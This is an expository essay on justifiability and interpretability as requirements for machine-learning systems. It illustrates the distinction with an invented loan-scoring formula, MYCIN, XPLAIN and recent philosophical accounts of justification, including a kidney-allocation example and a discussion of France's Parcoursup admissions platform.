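# Justifiability and interpretability as requirements for machine-learning systems

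## What the two requirements ask for

In machine learning, a program fits a model to data, so nobody has to write the model's rules by hand. Lenders use such models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to look for cancer. An organisation that commissions a model usually wants accurate predictions, but it can also require justifiability and interpretability. Justifiability means that someone must be able to show that the system's output is right or reasonable. Interpretability means that people must be able to extract knowledge from the model about relationships in the data or relationships the model has learned. A system can have either property without the other.

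Software engineers classify justifiability and interpretability as non-functional requirements, which state how well a system must work rather than what it must do. "Score every applicant" is a functional requirement, and "within two seconds" adds a non-functional one. In *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) use a broader definition from the software researcher Martin Glinz, "an attribute of or a constraint on a system". A literature review, *Classification, Challenges, and Automated Approaches to Handle Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), counts even accuracy as non-functional because it is a criterion for judging a system's operation, not one of the system's specific behaviours.

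The two definitions above follow *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2022), a sequel to the 2021 paper. It defines 35 qualities that an ML-enabled system might need. An ML-enabled system is software with at least one component trained on data, together with the people who act on its outputs. The three researchers drew their definitions from their own experience and a small sample of papers, websites, blogs and forums, so these are working definitions, not an agreed standard. Their definition of interpretability is close in wording to the one in *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which the 2022 paper does not cite. Murdoch and colleagues write of extracting "relevant" knowledge, by which they mean knowledge that gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient, for example,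 will want different knowledge from a model than an engineer checking an image classifier for racial discrimination.

### A loan model

A small invented model shows the difference. A bank's software gives each applicant a number, the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that she defaults divided by the chance that she repays:

log-odds of default = −2.0 − 0.3 × income + 0.8 × missed payments + 0.5 × postcode group

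Income is in units of 10,000 euros. The postcode group is 1 for districts where earlier borrowers defaulted more often, and 0 elsewhere. Training on past loans produced the four numbers in the formula.

One applicant earns 30,000 euros, has missed two payments and lives in postcode group 1. Her score is −2.0 − 0.9 + 1.6 + 0.5 = −0.8. A log-odds of *z* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which for her comes to 31%. The bank refuses anyone above 25%, so it refuses her. Strike out the postcode term and leave everything else alone, and her score drops to −1.3, or 21%, and the bank accepts her. (A bank that retrained the model without postcodes would probably get different weights on income and missed payments too. The 21% is the effect of deleting the term, not a forecast of what a retrained model would output.)

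Anyone can read from the weights that each further missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2. Each extra 10,000 euros of income multiplies them by about 0.74, and living in postcode group 1 by about 1.65. Reading the formula this way is interpretation, because the analyst learns something about the bank's past borrowers, or at least about what the model extracted from their records. Murdoch and colleagues caution that such relationships are generally not causal, so the postcode weight of 0.5 is no reason to think that the applicant would become a safer borrower by moving house. They also caution against interpreting weights that shift when the training data change slightly.

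None of this justifies the refusal, because a justification needs a norm, meaning a rule, purpose or standard that someone sets outside the model. Suppose the bank's lending policy tells staff to judge applicants on their own finances and payment record, and to refuse those whose estimated risk on that basis exceeds 25%. The refusal is unjustified under that policy, because it depends on the applicant's postcode, which is not part of her finances or payment record, and her estimated risk without it is no more than 25%. If the policy instead allows any input that predicts default, the same refusal is justified. The model's weights are identical in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from them which policy applies.

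The 25% limit is not in the model's weights either. If the bank raised the limit to 35%, it would lend to this applicant without changing the model. So a justification has to cover parts of the system that an interpretation of the model does not.

The two requirements also differ when the applicant asks why the bank refused her. Deleting the postcode term would have reversed the decision, as would one missed payment instead of two (17%) or an income of 40,000 euros, which would have brought her just under the limit. The formula provides no basis for calling any one of these *the* reason. A lending norm can provide one, for instance if it makes payment record a proper ground for refusal but not address.

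### Explainability and transparency

Much of the confusion about justifiability and interpretability comes from two related terms, explainability and transparency. Habibullah and colleagues grouped most of their 35 qualities into six clusters by similarity of meaning or purpose. One cluster covers qualities related to understanding a system's internal decisions or results. It appears to consist of these four terms, since the number of search results reported for the cluster (3,978) equals the sum for the four.

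Their definitions still differ. Explainability is the extent to which people can explain the system's internal mechanics in human terms. The loan software is easy to explain because it adds up four numbers, converts the total to a probability and compares that with 25%. Transparency is the extent to which a user can infer why the system made a particular decision. If the bank keeps the formula secret, its staff can explain the mechanics but the applicant can't infer why she was refused, so the system is explainable but not transparent to her. Interpretability concerns what people can learn from the model about borrowers, and justifiability concerns whether there are good reasons for the refusal.

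Other researchers distinguish these terms differently. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and found that authors only sometimes treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms. They define a system as explainable with respect to a given aspect, for a given addressee in a given context, if an explainer can give information that enables the addressee to understand that aspect. Under this definition, the claim that a loan model is explainable is incomplete unless it includes which aspect can be explained and to whom.

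Five years later, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) reported in *In Terms of Explainability* that there was still no universally applicable definition of an explainable system. They use "interpretability" for a system's ability to provide meaning to a human in understandable terms. By that wording, software that sends the applicant a clear letter might count as interpretable even if nobody could learn anything from the model about who defaults. A contract that requires a system to be "interpretable" without defining the term could therefore commit a supplier to quite different things.

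### Right, reasonable, and about what

The definition of justifiability covers outputs that are right or reasonable. An output is right if it agrees with a fact that someone can check, and reasonable if it is acceptable under a norm. The loan software produces outputs of both kinds, one after another.

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the formula gives 31% for these inputs. Whether 31% is a good estimate of her risk is also a question of fact, but a harder one. A single borrower either defaults or repays, and neither outcome refutes a probability of 31%. The bank can only check the estimate over a group, by seeing whether roughly 31 in 100 borrowers with such scores default. But it refuses people with such scores, so it never sees whether they would have repaid. The refusal is a decision, and no fact makes it correct in the way that a fact makes a sum correct. It can be reasonable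 or unreasonable under the bank's policy or under the law, and the two may conflict.

The definition also leaves open whether the thing to defend is one output or the whole system. Either can be defensible when the other is not. The bank might fairly defend using its software by showing that it has cut losses and treated most applicants in line with policy, yet have no defence for refusing this applicant. Conversely, a carelessly built model will often refuse people whom any sensible lender would refuse, and those refusals are defensible even though the model is not. A decision subject, the person the output decides something about, will normally care about her own case, whereas a regulator or a board may care more about the cases as a whole.

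Habibullah and colleagues charted which elements of a system (training data, learning algorithm, model, results, or the whole system) 19 of their 35 qualities apply to, but interpretability and justifiability are not among the 19. The wording of the definitions suggests that interpretability applies to a model and the data behind it, while justifiability applies to a system's output. The loan limit shows why this difference matters.

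### Four combinations

Four small invented cases show that the properties vary independently.

- The bank drops the postcode term and keeps the rest of the formula. Its policy allows refusal on income and payment record above a stated risk, and it has checked the risk estimates against past loans. Staff can read the model and can defend what it outputs, so the system has both properties.
- The bank keeps the postcode term under the policy that restricts it to an applicant's own finances and record. Everyone can see what the model learned, and nobody can defend the refusal of the applicant above. This is interpretability alone.
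- A school uses a very large neural network to draw up its timetable. No one can say what the network has learned about timetables. But a short program can confirm that no teacher is in two rooms at once and that every class has its hours, and those are the conditions the school set. This is justifiability alone, and machine-checked mathematical proofs work on the same principle.
- An employer uses a similar network to score job candidates from video recordings. No one can read the network, and the employer has never stated what a good score is supposed to track, nor compared scores with later performance. The system has neither property.

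The timetable is the easiest case for achieving justifiability without interpretability, because the school can write its norm as a list of conditions and a program can check them all with little computation. Hiring and lending norms can seldom be written that way.

### Accounts of an output

People who want a system to be justifiable or interpretable usually ask for an account of what it did. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish two ways to provide one. With model-based interpretability, the builders use only models that people can read directly, like the loan formula, which may reduce predictive accuracy. With post hoc interpretability, they train whatever model predicts best and analyse it afterwards. A post hoc explanation is the result of this analysis for a model that people cannot read. Producing it doesn't change the predictions, but it may misdescribe the model.

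An account is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Murdoch and colleagues use "faithful" for information that is true to the process under study, and "descriptive accuracy" for the degree to which a method objectively captures the relationships a model has learned. An account is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that her income is too low for the sum she asked to borrow. This explanation is plausible, since lenders do refuse people for that reason, but it is unfaithful, because the sum she asked for is not in the formula. If the bank wrote instead that she had lost 0.5 on her postcode, the explanation would be faithful but incomplete, and she would probably find it absurd.

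An explanation can also be faithful without justifying the decision. The postcode letter describes the software correctly, and the applicant can use that description as her best argument against the decision.

### How much attention each has received

Machine-learning researchers use the word "interpretability" far more often than "justifiability". Habibullah and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for papers up to September 2021 that combined the name of a quality with terms such as "machine learning" or "deep learning". They found 2,418 papers for interpretability, 851 for transparency, 706 for explainability and 3 for justifiability. They read the titles and abstracts of those three and agreed that none concerned justifiability as a requirement on a machine-learning system.

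A ratio of 800 to 1 exaggerates the difference in actual research. The researchers did not screen the papers for most qualities with more than 1,200 results, including interpretability, so 2,418 is only an upper limit on the number of relevant papers. For explainability, they judged 44 of a sample of 50 papers relevant, though their agreement on which ones was weak. Each search also used only the name of the quality, so it could have missed a paper about "justifying" a classifier's decisions. The researchers suspected that different terms explained the thin results for testability and for retrainability, the ability to retrain a model on new data. The same may well be true of justifiability.

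In the 2021 interviews, however, only one of the ten practitioners brought up justifiability and one brought up interpretability, while eight mentioned accuracy or correctness. In a later survey, also published under the main title *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff gave respondents short definitions of 25 qualities and asked how important each was. They analysed up to 30 responses, half of them from Sweden. Justifiability is 11th in the resulting chart and interpretability is 18th.

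That ordering is weakly supported. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents in industry gave justifiability an average of 3.89 and interpretability 3.78. Those who worked in both industry and academia gave 4.13 and 4.00. Academics reversed the order, with 3.17 and 3.25. Differences of about a tenth of a point among 30 people are too small to establish that practitioners value justifiability more, but they suggest that people who see the two defined side by side rate them about equally. This is hard to reconcile with the literature, in which thousands of papers mention interpretability and three mention justifiability.

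In 2021, Habibullah and Horkoff listed justifiability among the qualities that needed definitions, measurements and methods. The definitions that followed were one sentence each. Measurement has lagged for machine-learning requirements generally. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) notes that published definitions often don't clearly describe how to measure the quality they define.

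## Expert systems that could show their rules but not defend them

Machine-learning researchers have written little about justifiability under that name, but researchers in an older branch of artificial intelligence studied the problem at length. In the 1970s and 1980s, they built expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying rules that people wrote by hand. Anyone could read the rules, but several of the researchers found that a user who had read them might still have no idea why the advice was sound. They called this missing explanation "justification".

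### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules from experts. Each conclusion had a certainty factor, a number indicating how strongly the premises supported it. The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that draw conclusions about identity. When one of those rules depended on an unknown fact, the program made finding that fact a new goal, then tried further rules or asked the doctor.

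Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how MYCIN explained these steps. During a consultation, it stored a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each and whether they had succeeded. The rules were built from a library of only 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule as a sentence. When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN moved up the tree from the current question to the goal it served. When the doctor typed HOW, it moved down the tree to the rules or answers behind a fact.

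In their sample consultation, question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints Rule 037, which it is using to find the organism's category. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative on a standard staining test, rod-shaped, and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule concludes with certainty 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. It also assigns certainty 0.1 to a particular species outside that family.

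When the doctor asks WHY a second time, MYCIN moves up to the next goal and explains that Rule 003 uses the category to determine the organism's identity. The doctor then asks HOW the program concluded that the organism is facultative, and it cites Rule 027, which supported this with certainty 0.8. When the doctor asks HOW about the staining result, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

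These explanations were faithful because MYCIN printed the rules it actually ran. The exception was the order in which it tried rules, which programmers described by hand in the explanation routines and could in principle have got wrong. But the explanations did not tell the doctor why an infection caught outside hospital should point to the Enterobacteriaceae. When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN showed the rule that needed the fact it was asking for, but it could not justify that rule to a doctor who doubted it.

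### What the tetracycline rule left out

The gap became obvious when William Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, through a tutoring program named GUIDON. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited reprint of his 1983 article, takes as his example a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8. The reason for the rule is a short chain:

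1. In a young child, the drug binds in growing bones.
2. The child's permanent teeth discolour.
3. That is an undesirable change to the body.
4. So the doctor should not give the drug.

The first two steps are facts about the body. The third is a norm, since it depends on people not wanting blackened teeth. MYCIN contained none of these steps but still withheld the drug correctly, because the intermediate steps are the same for every young child, so a program can skip them. Skipping them causes problems in unusual cases. A doctor who knows that the rule protects teeth can see that it should be broken if no other drug would save the child's life, but someone who has only the rule can't tell it apart from a rule against giving a lethal poison.

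Besides the tetracycline case, Wallis and Shortliffe point to a rule for choosing the drug carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another kind of antibiotic. The two drugs are paired because they reinforce each other against serious infections with one species of bacteria, but the rule omits this reason.

Clancey reports that the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed probability with judgements of cost and benefit. A factor of 0.4 for some organism might partly reflect how often it causes the disease and partly how important it is to consider it when choosing treatment, and a reader of the rule could not separate the two. The loan software at least keeps its estimate of risk separate from its policy, the 25% limit.

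The experts often couldn't supply the missing reasons. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why rules they believed and followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. He concluded that experienced doctors use shortcuts that have evolved to cope with ordinary problems. He also mentions that medical students long learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that account, but it still helps students remember a useful rule.

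Clancey used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, and meant making a rule clear more than vindicating it. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wrote that in the 1970s he and his colleagues had thought of the causal and social background to a rule as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. He now called that background a design rationale written after the fact, which helps people to interpret and improve the rule but does not prove it correct. I think the later view is also right for justifiability, because the tetracycline chain justifies the rule only if the drug really does discolour teeth, and writing the chain down is not evidence that it does.

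### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

William Swartout found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis. Doctors give this drug to strengthen and steady the heartbeat, and the effective dose is close to the poisonous one. In 1979 he let medical students and fellows run the program and noted their questions. The program could translate its code into English to show how it calculated a figure, but it could not explain why a step made sense. When one user asked why it was recommending a temporary reduction, Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

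*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such a program to a cake recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer knew the reasons but left them out, because the code runs without them. To remedy this, Swartout had a second program, XPLAIN, write the expert system and record how it did so.

XPLAIN starts with two bodies of knowledge, a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model holds causal facts. For example, too much digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. High calcium or low potassium in the blood has the same effect. The domain principles are general methods. One of them, which applies to any drug, is to check the patient for any finding that contributes to the same danger as the drug, and to reduce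 the dose if the finding is present.

The writing then proceeds from the general to the specific.

1. XPLAIN takes the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate poisoning.
2. It selects the principle above, because the principle's goal matches.
3. It searches the causal model for findings that fit the principle, and gets high calcium and low potassium.
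4. It fills in the general method once for each finding, which produces two concrete instructions to check the blood and adjust the dose.
5. It combines the two instructions. Before making a separate reduction for each finding, it confirms that neither finding causes the other and that their effects add up.

At each step in building the advisor, XPLAIN saves the principle it used and the facts that matched. When the finished advisor requests the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", the explanation routine looks up this record. It prints that the system is anticipating digitalis poisoning, that low potassium and excess digitalis both promote the same dangerous change in the heart, and that the system therefore reduces the dose if potassium is low. This explanation justifies the instruction and is also faithful, because the principle and the causal facts did produce the instruction.

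XPLAIN doesn't justify everything. In one of Swartout's examples, a patient has a calcium level of 13, above the threshold of 11, and the advisor multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. XPLAIN can cite a reason for reducing the dose but not for reducing it by a fifth, because the links in its causal model have no numbers attached. It also has no justification for the principles and causal claims it starts from. If a medical claim in the model were false, the program would cite it in the same way as a true one.

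Still, requiring reasons exposed a mistake. The old advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as making patients more sensitive to digitalis, and it reported this step accurately whenever a user asked. While rebuilding the program, Swartout and his colleagues noticed that myxedema did not meet the condition that effects be additive. They went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the correction belonged in a different part of the calculation. Users could have read the old explanation many times without noticing the error.

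### Which explanations persuaded auditors

Swartout showed that a program could cite reasons, but he did not run a controlled test of whether users cared. Ye and Johnson (1995) ran one in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of the steps it had taken, a justification giving the grounds for those steps, and a description of its overall strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

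The study had 20 participants from one profession, so its result is suggestive at best. It also measured acceptance, which is desirable only when the advice is good. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to extend to other fields where decisions are matters of judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A persuasive justification for bad advice would do the most harm in those fields, because users have few other ways to judge the advice. Later experiments tested whether explanations help people to catch wrong outputs.

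### An argument built separately for the user

MYCIN and XPLAIN drew their explanations from the program's own workings or the record of its construction. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, dropped that restriction. They objected that existing explanations were little more than detailed traces, which suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users. In their approach, a second problem-solving process builds the explanation after the expert system has reached its conclusion.

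*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguishes the line of reasoning that the system followed from the line of explanation that a second process constructs. The second process takes some elements of the original reasoning, looks for "plausible connections" between them, and may add information that the system never used. If the original strategy is too complicated for a user, the second process can substitute a simpler one. Wick defends this by comparing it to what human experts do, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbook knowledge when someone asks.

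The resulting account may not describe how the program reached its decision. An explainer could defend the loan refusal by citing the applicant's modest income and two missed payments, and leave out the postcode term that tipped the decision. The comparison with human experts does little to answer this objection, since people who reconstruct their reasons can also leave out the one that mattered.

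Yet a separate argument can work as a check if the explainer has to meet a fixed norm. If the bank's policy restricts the explainer to the applicant's finances and payment record, it can't complete an argument for the refusal, and the bank can infer from this failure that something is wrong with the decision. Wick saw a similar use for systems that had learned some of their rules from experience, because trying to justify those rules might reveal exceptions that the learning process had missed. It is still disputed whether a successful argument justifies an output that it played no part in producing.

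### From written rules to learned weights

Like the tetracycline rule, the loan formula omits the reasons that would justify its output. A doctor or a loan applicant could therefore find a trained model as readable as MYCIN and still not know why they should accept its output.

These remedies work less well for learned models. MYCIN's rules came from medical practice, so even when the physician who supplied a rule couldn't defend it, Clancey could look for the reason in medical science. Swartout could write the reasons down first and generate the program from them. But training set the postcode weight to 0.5 because that value fitted the past loans, and even a complete record of the training would not include a justification for treating people from one district as worse risks.

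An analyst can still look for a justification afterwards, for instance by asking why borrowers in those districts defaulted more often. She may find nothing, or she may find that a large employer closed, which would explain the old defaults but give the bank little reason to expect new ones. The bank's staff can give reasons for using postcodes as an input and for setting the limit at 25%, and a court can judge those choices or someone can check them against a policy.

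## The case for asking for reasons that justify the output

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) hold that people can defend a system's decisions without knowing why training produced its weights. They argue that a right to a justification, rather than a right to an explanation, matters to the people subject to those decisions. They conclude that people can trust a reliable model whose use is justifiable, even when nobody can explain how it works.

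The three authors criticise post hoc explanations of models that people cannot read. They favour readable models for critical decisions, but they doubt that the developers of leading systems will switch to simpler models, and for images or free text an equally good simple model may not exist.

### What an explanation leaves open

LIME, a popular post hoc method, explains one prediction at a time. Suppose a complex model refuses a loan to an applicant, Steve. LIME fits a simple surrogate model that approximates the complex one for inputs close to Steve's. The surrogate is a weighted sum like the loan formula, and its weights serve as the explanation. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, because a single weighted sum can approximate the complex model near one applicant but not everywhere. Babic and colleagues therefore regard Steve's weights as a rationalisation of the refusal.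 They make the same complaint about SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each input.

They also argue that a perfectly accurate account of how a system reached its output would often leave the important question unanswered. Researchers at Stanford trained a neural network on health records to predict which patients would die within 3 to 12 months. A doctor could explain to a patient exactly how the network reached its prediction, but that would not settle whether the patient should have been told about it.

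Babic and colleagues' other example is an invented program that allocates organs. It is simple and public, and it weighs the accepted medical factors properly, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. People who understood this program would trust it less. So understanding is not sufficient for trust, and Babic and colleagues think it isn't necessary either, since patients trust paracetamol even though pharmacologists still don't fully know how it works.

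The sports-car example supports a narrower conclusion than Babic and colleagues need. A patient who can read the program discovers the arbitrary rule at once, while someone who sees only the resulting queue might need hundreds of cases to notice it. They concede in a footnote that understanding can be a good ground for distrust. The example shows that an account of how a model works doesn't make its decisions acceptable, but it also gives one reason to want such an account.

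### Motivating and normative reasons

The argument centres on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act under some standard, whether or not it moved anyone.

They illustrate it with John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test the donation and tell him the result. He could ask his doctor for a test but can't be bothered. His wish to find out is a motivating reason, and it fully explains the donation. It doesn't justify the donation, because he could have learned just as much from the doctor's test without putting other patients at risk.

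Applied to models, the argument runs as follows.

1. An explanation of a decision should give the motivating reason or, since models have no motives, whatever actually produced the output.
2. For complex models, nobody can supply this. Post hoc methods promise it and deliver an approximation.
3. The approximation is not a good normative reason either, because the method looks for a simple formula that agrees with the model and takes no account of moral considerations.
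4. Whether a decision is morally acceptable depends on normative reasons, and people can look for those without opening the model.
5. So organisations should give normative reasons for what their models decide.

Step 2 is partly an empirical claim about today's methods, and better methods would weaken it. Step 4 would still hold, so the position depends mostly on that step.

Babic and colleagues support step 4 with the example of appeals judges. A US federal appeals judge normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact, including its judgments about which witnesses were credible. She asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is biased toward the police, but this makes no legal difference if the stated reasons hold up. Several legal arguments can lead to the same result,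 and the trial judge may not know what actually influenced her decision.

The analogy is weaker in two places. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal however good the written opinion was, so motives are not always irrelevant even there. Also, a trial judge writes and signs the opinion, whereas somebody else has to write the reasons for a model's ranking of patients. They acknowledge a related difference, that an appeal reviews an existing justification, while a person subject to a decision is often asking for the first one.

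### Tom's place in the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, a patient who needs a kidney. There are too few kidneys for everyone, and an algorithm has put him low in the queue. They would answer his complaint with moral reasoning that compares him with other patients: how badly he needs the organ, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health he would probably gain. They would add constraints that hold whatever the consequences, such as never counting his race or religion.

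To show that this reasoning can condemn a decision, they invent an extreme case in which an algorithm ranks 100 patients in a queue. Fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and fifty are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The algorithm gives the white patients positions 1 to 50 and the Black patients positions 51 to 100. Tom, who is Black, is number 57, and it is hard to think of a reason that would justify his place.

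Someone might still claim that the hospital drew the positions by lot and so treated everyone alike. Babic and colleagues think a lottery could be a fair way to hand out scarce vaccine in an emergency but would normally be the wrong way to allocate organs. Anyone who saw the whole queue could also reject the claim without examining the algorithm, because a fair lottery would put all fifty white patients first only about once in 10^29 draws. But people often need to see many decisions to judge a reason for one. Tom couldn't reject the claim from his own position, because there is nothing odd about being 57th out of 100.

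In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule still justifies the refusals if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not if staff more often fail to recognise illness in Black patients. If the hospital then switched to treating the poorest first, refusals might even out between the two groups, but changing the rule partway through would need its own justification.

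These cases motivate the definition that a system is justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. The justification can appeal to the process, the outcomes or both. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* takes a related position on similar grounds. It recommends evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes because the explanations people want are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems.

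### A norm outside the system

Other defenders of justifiability disagree with Babic and colleagues about which standard the reasons must meet and who should supply them. Clément Henin, who applied his research to the system that allocates heart grafts in France, and Daniel Le Métayer tie justification to an external norm. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes how they distinguish it from explanation. On their account, an explanation gives someone knowledge about the system alone, while a justification is a judgment about whether an outcome is good, so it needs a reference outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm.

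Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined exchange. A bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her debts exceed 45% of her income, the limit in its credit policy, which is based on national consumer-credit rules. She objects that she has just found a permanent job. The bank replies that the limit protects borrowers from excessive debt and that it must apply the same limit to everyone.

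An outsider can check this kind of justification, because the limit is written down and the ratio can be calculated. It also gives the applicant something specific to dispute. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to contest a decision need to see its rationale as well as how the system works. But a decision can comply with a bad norm, and citing the 45% limit won't help an applicant who thinks the limit itself is unfair.

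### An algorithm that argues for its own recommendation

Savulescu and a different co-author also defend a more demanding version. They imagine an unreadable model that makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on the relevant subject, including moral philosophy, that writes an argument for why the recommendation is correct. The argument should cite the features that make the recommendation correct, and its recipients should be able to follow it.

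In their example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years but would cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. Shared meals are central to Dave's culture, and he would see little point in living without them. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy because she has overlooked this. The system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which correlates in its data with how patients value food and how they tolerate the treatment.

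Dave would learn from a faithful explanation that his ethnicity influenced the recommendation, and he might well reject good advice because of it. With a justification, he and Susan would learn about the meals, and Susan could then see what was missing from her own reasoning. On this account, the model's inputs usually stand in for whatever makes a decision correct, so knowing which inputs mattered seldom helps anyone judge the decision.

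One objection is that reliability should matter more than eloquence. Suppose one system is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while another is right 80% of the time and gives arguments for its answers. Savulescu and his co-author reply that the second system's argument may reveal a fact that defeats the first system's answer in a given case.

A user could be right to side with the second system because of its argument, but the argument would have to be very good. On a yes-or-no question, if the two systems make their mistakes independently, the first is right in about 96% of their disagreements, or odds of roughly 25 to 1. To outweigh those odds, the argument would have to be at least 25 times as likely to convince the user when the second system is right as when it is wrong. A recorded allergy to the proposed drug could meet that test, but a well-written paragraph about the patient's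 best interests probably could not.

### Reasons that recipients can accept

Tajouri and colleagues reject the idea that a justification must cite an external norm. For them, a justification aims to win the recipient's reasoned agreement. They take this from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that no argument is binding in itself and that arguers have to start from what their audience can accept. From the philosopher Jürgen Habermas they take a classification of the ways in which people can be rational, and they use it to distinguish four kinds of justification:

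- A technical justification appeals to scientific soundness.
- A norm-oriented justification appeals to compliance with a legal or moral norm, even one that played no part in the system's design.
- An expressive justification appeals to values that the recipient recognises as her own.
- A communicative justification emerges from a discussion in which both sides look for the better argument.

Tajouri and colleagues apply the four to university admissions in France. Since 2018, school-leavers have applied through a national platform, Parcoursup. It replaced a system in which universities often had to draw lots between equally good candidates for crowded subjects such as medicine and law, a practice with no legal basis, as France's highest administrative court pointed out in 2017. According to Tajouri and colleagues, Parcoursup uses the Gale-Shapley algorithm, a published procedure that matches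 applicants with courses so that no applicant and course would both prefer each other to the match they got. Each department sets its own criteria and assesses applicants either by hand or with local software.

Applicants file around 23,000 appeals a year with the regional education authorities. A single department may also receive 500 to 1,000 requests, which universities sometimes answer with standard letters.

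None of the four kinds of justification works well here. The ministry can argue on technical grounds that its algorithm is fairer and more advanced than the old one, but applicants want to know which courses were realistic for them. It can argue that the system is lawful, but few rejected applicants dispute that. They object because they believe good students deserve the course of their choice. The ministry presents the platform as an efficient way to match preferences with places, while families object that nobody looked at their child as a person. Applicants who want to discuss their case with the people who run the course seldom get the chance.

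Some of the stated reasons are also evasive. Tajouri and colleagues cite a 2024 book about appeals against Parcoursup, which reports that the rules forbid departments to select Master's students by grades. The director of one law programme admitted in the book that selection is based on grades anyway. The separate platform for Master's courses then records that a rejected student reached a "satisfactory level", while admitted students had an "excellent level".

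The Gale-Shapley algorithm is a fixed, publicly documented procedure with no learned component. Applicants' dissatisfaction therefore can't come from an unreadable neural network, although some of it does come from departments that don't disclose how they select. Their dissatisfaction is good evidence that explaining an algorithm and justifying its results are different tasks. It is weaker evidence for dialogue, the remedy that Tajouri and colleagues prefer, because they didn't test whether applicants who got a real discussion found their rejection easier to accept. Many applicants might not find it easier when good candidates outnumber places.

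Acceptance is also an awkward standard, because people can accept bad reasons from a persuasive source and refuse good ones when the stakes are high. Tajouri and colleagues try to avoid this problem by asking whether the recipient can endorse the reasons through reasoned deliberation, even if the outcome is bad for her. That standard is better, but a university can't tell whether it has met it by counting complaints.

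The four accounts compare as follows.

| Account | What needs justifying | Standard | To whom | Who supplies the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | How the system's use distributes benefits and harms, including single outcomes such as Tom's | Society's moral commitments, applied to process, outcomes or both | The person affected and society | People, through moral reasoning |
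| Henin and Le Métayer | A decision that someone contests | A legal or ethical norm outside the system | The person contesting it | The decision-maker |
| Savulescu and his co-author | A single recommendation | The features that make it correct in its context | The user and the person affected | A second model, with a person checking its argument |
| Tajouri and colleagues | The decision and the process behind it | Whether the recipient can endorse the reasons after deliberation | The recipient | Whoever issues the decision, ideally in dialogue |

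### When norms conflict

All four accounts need some standard, and people disagree about standards. Giving a kidney to whoever would gain the most healthy years favours the young, while giving it to whoever has waited longest may not. Babic and colleagues don't say which standard should prevail. They expect the answer to vary with context and industry, and leave the balancing of rival moral theories to later work.

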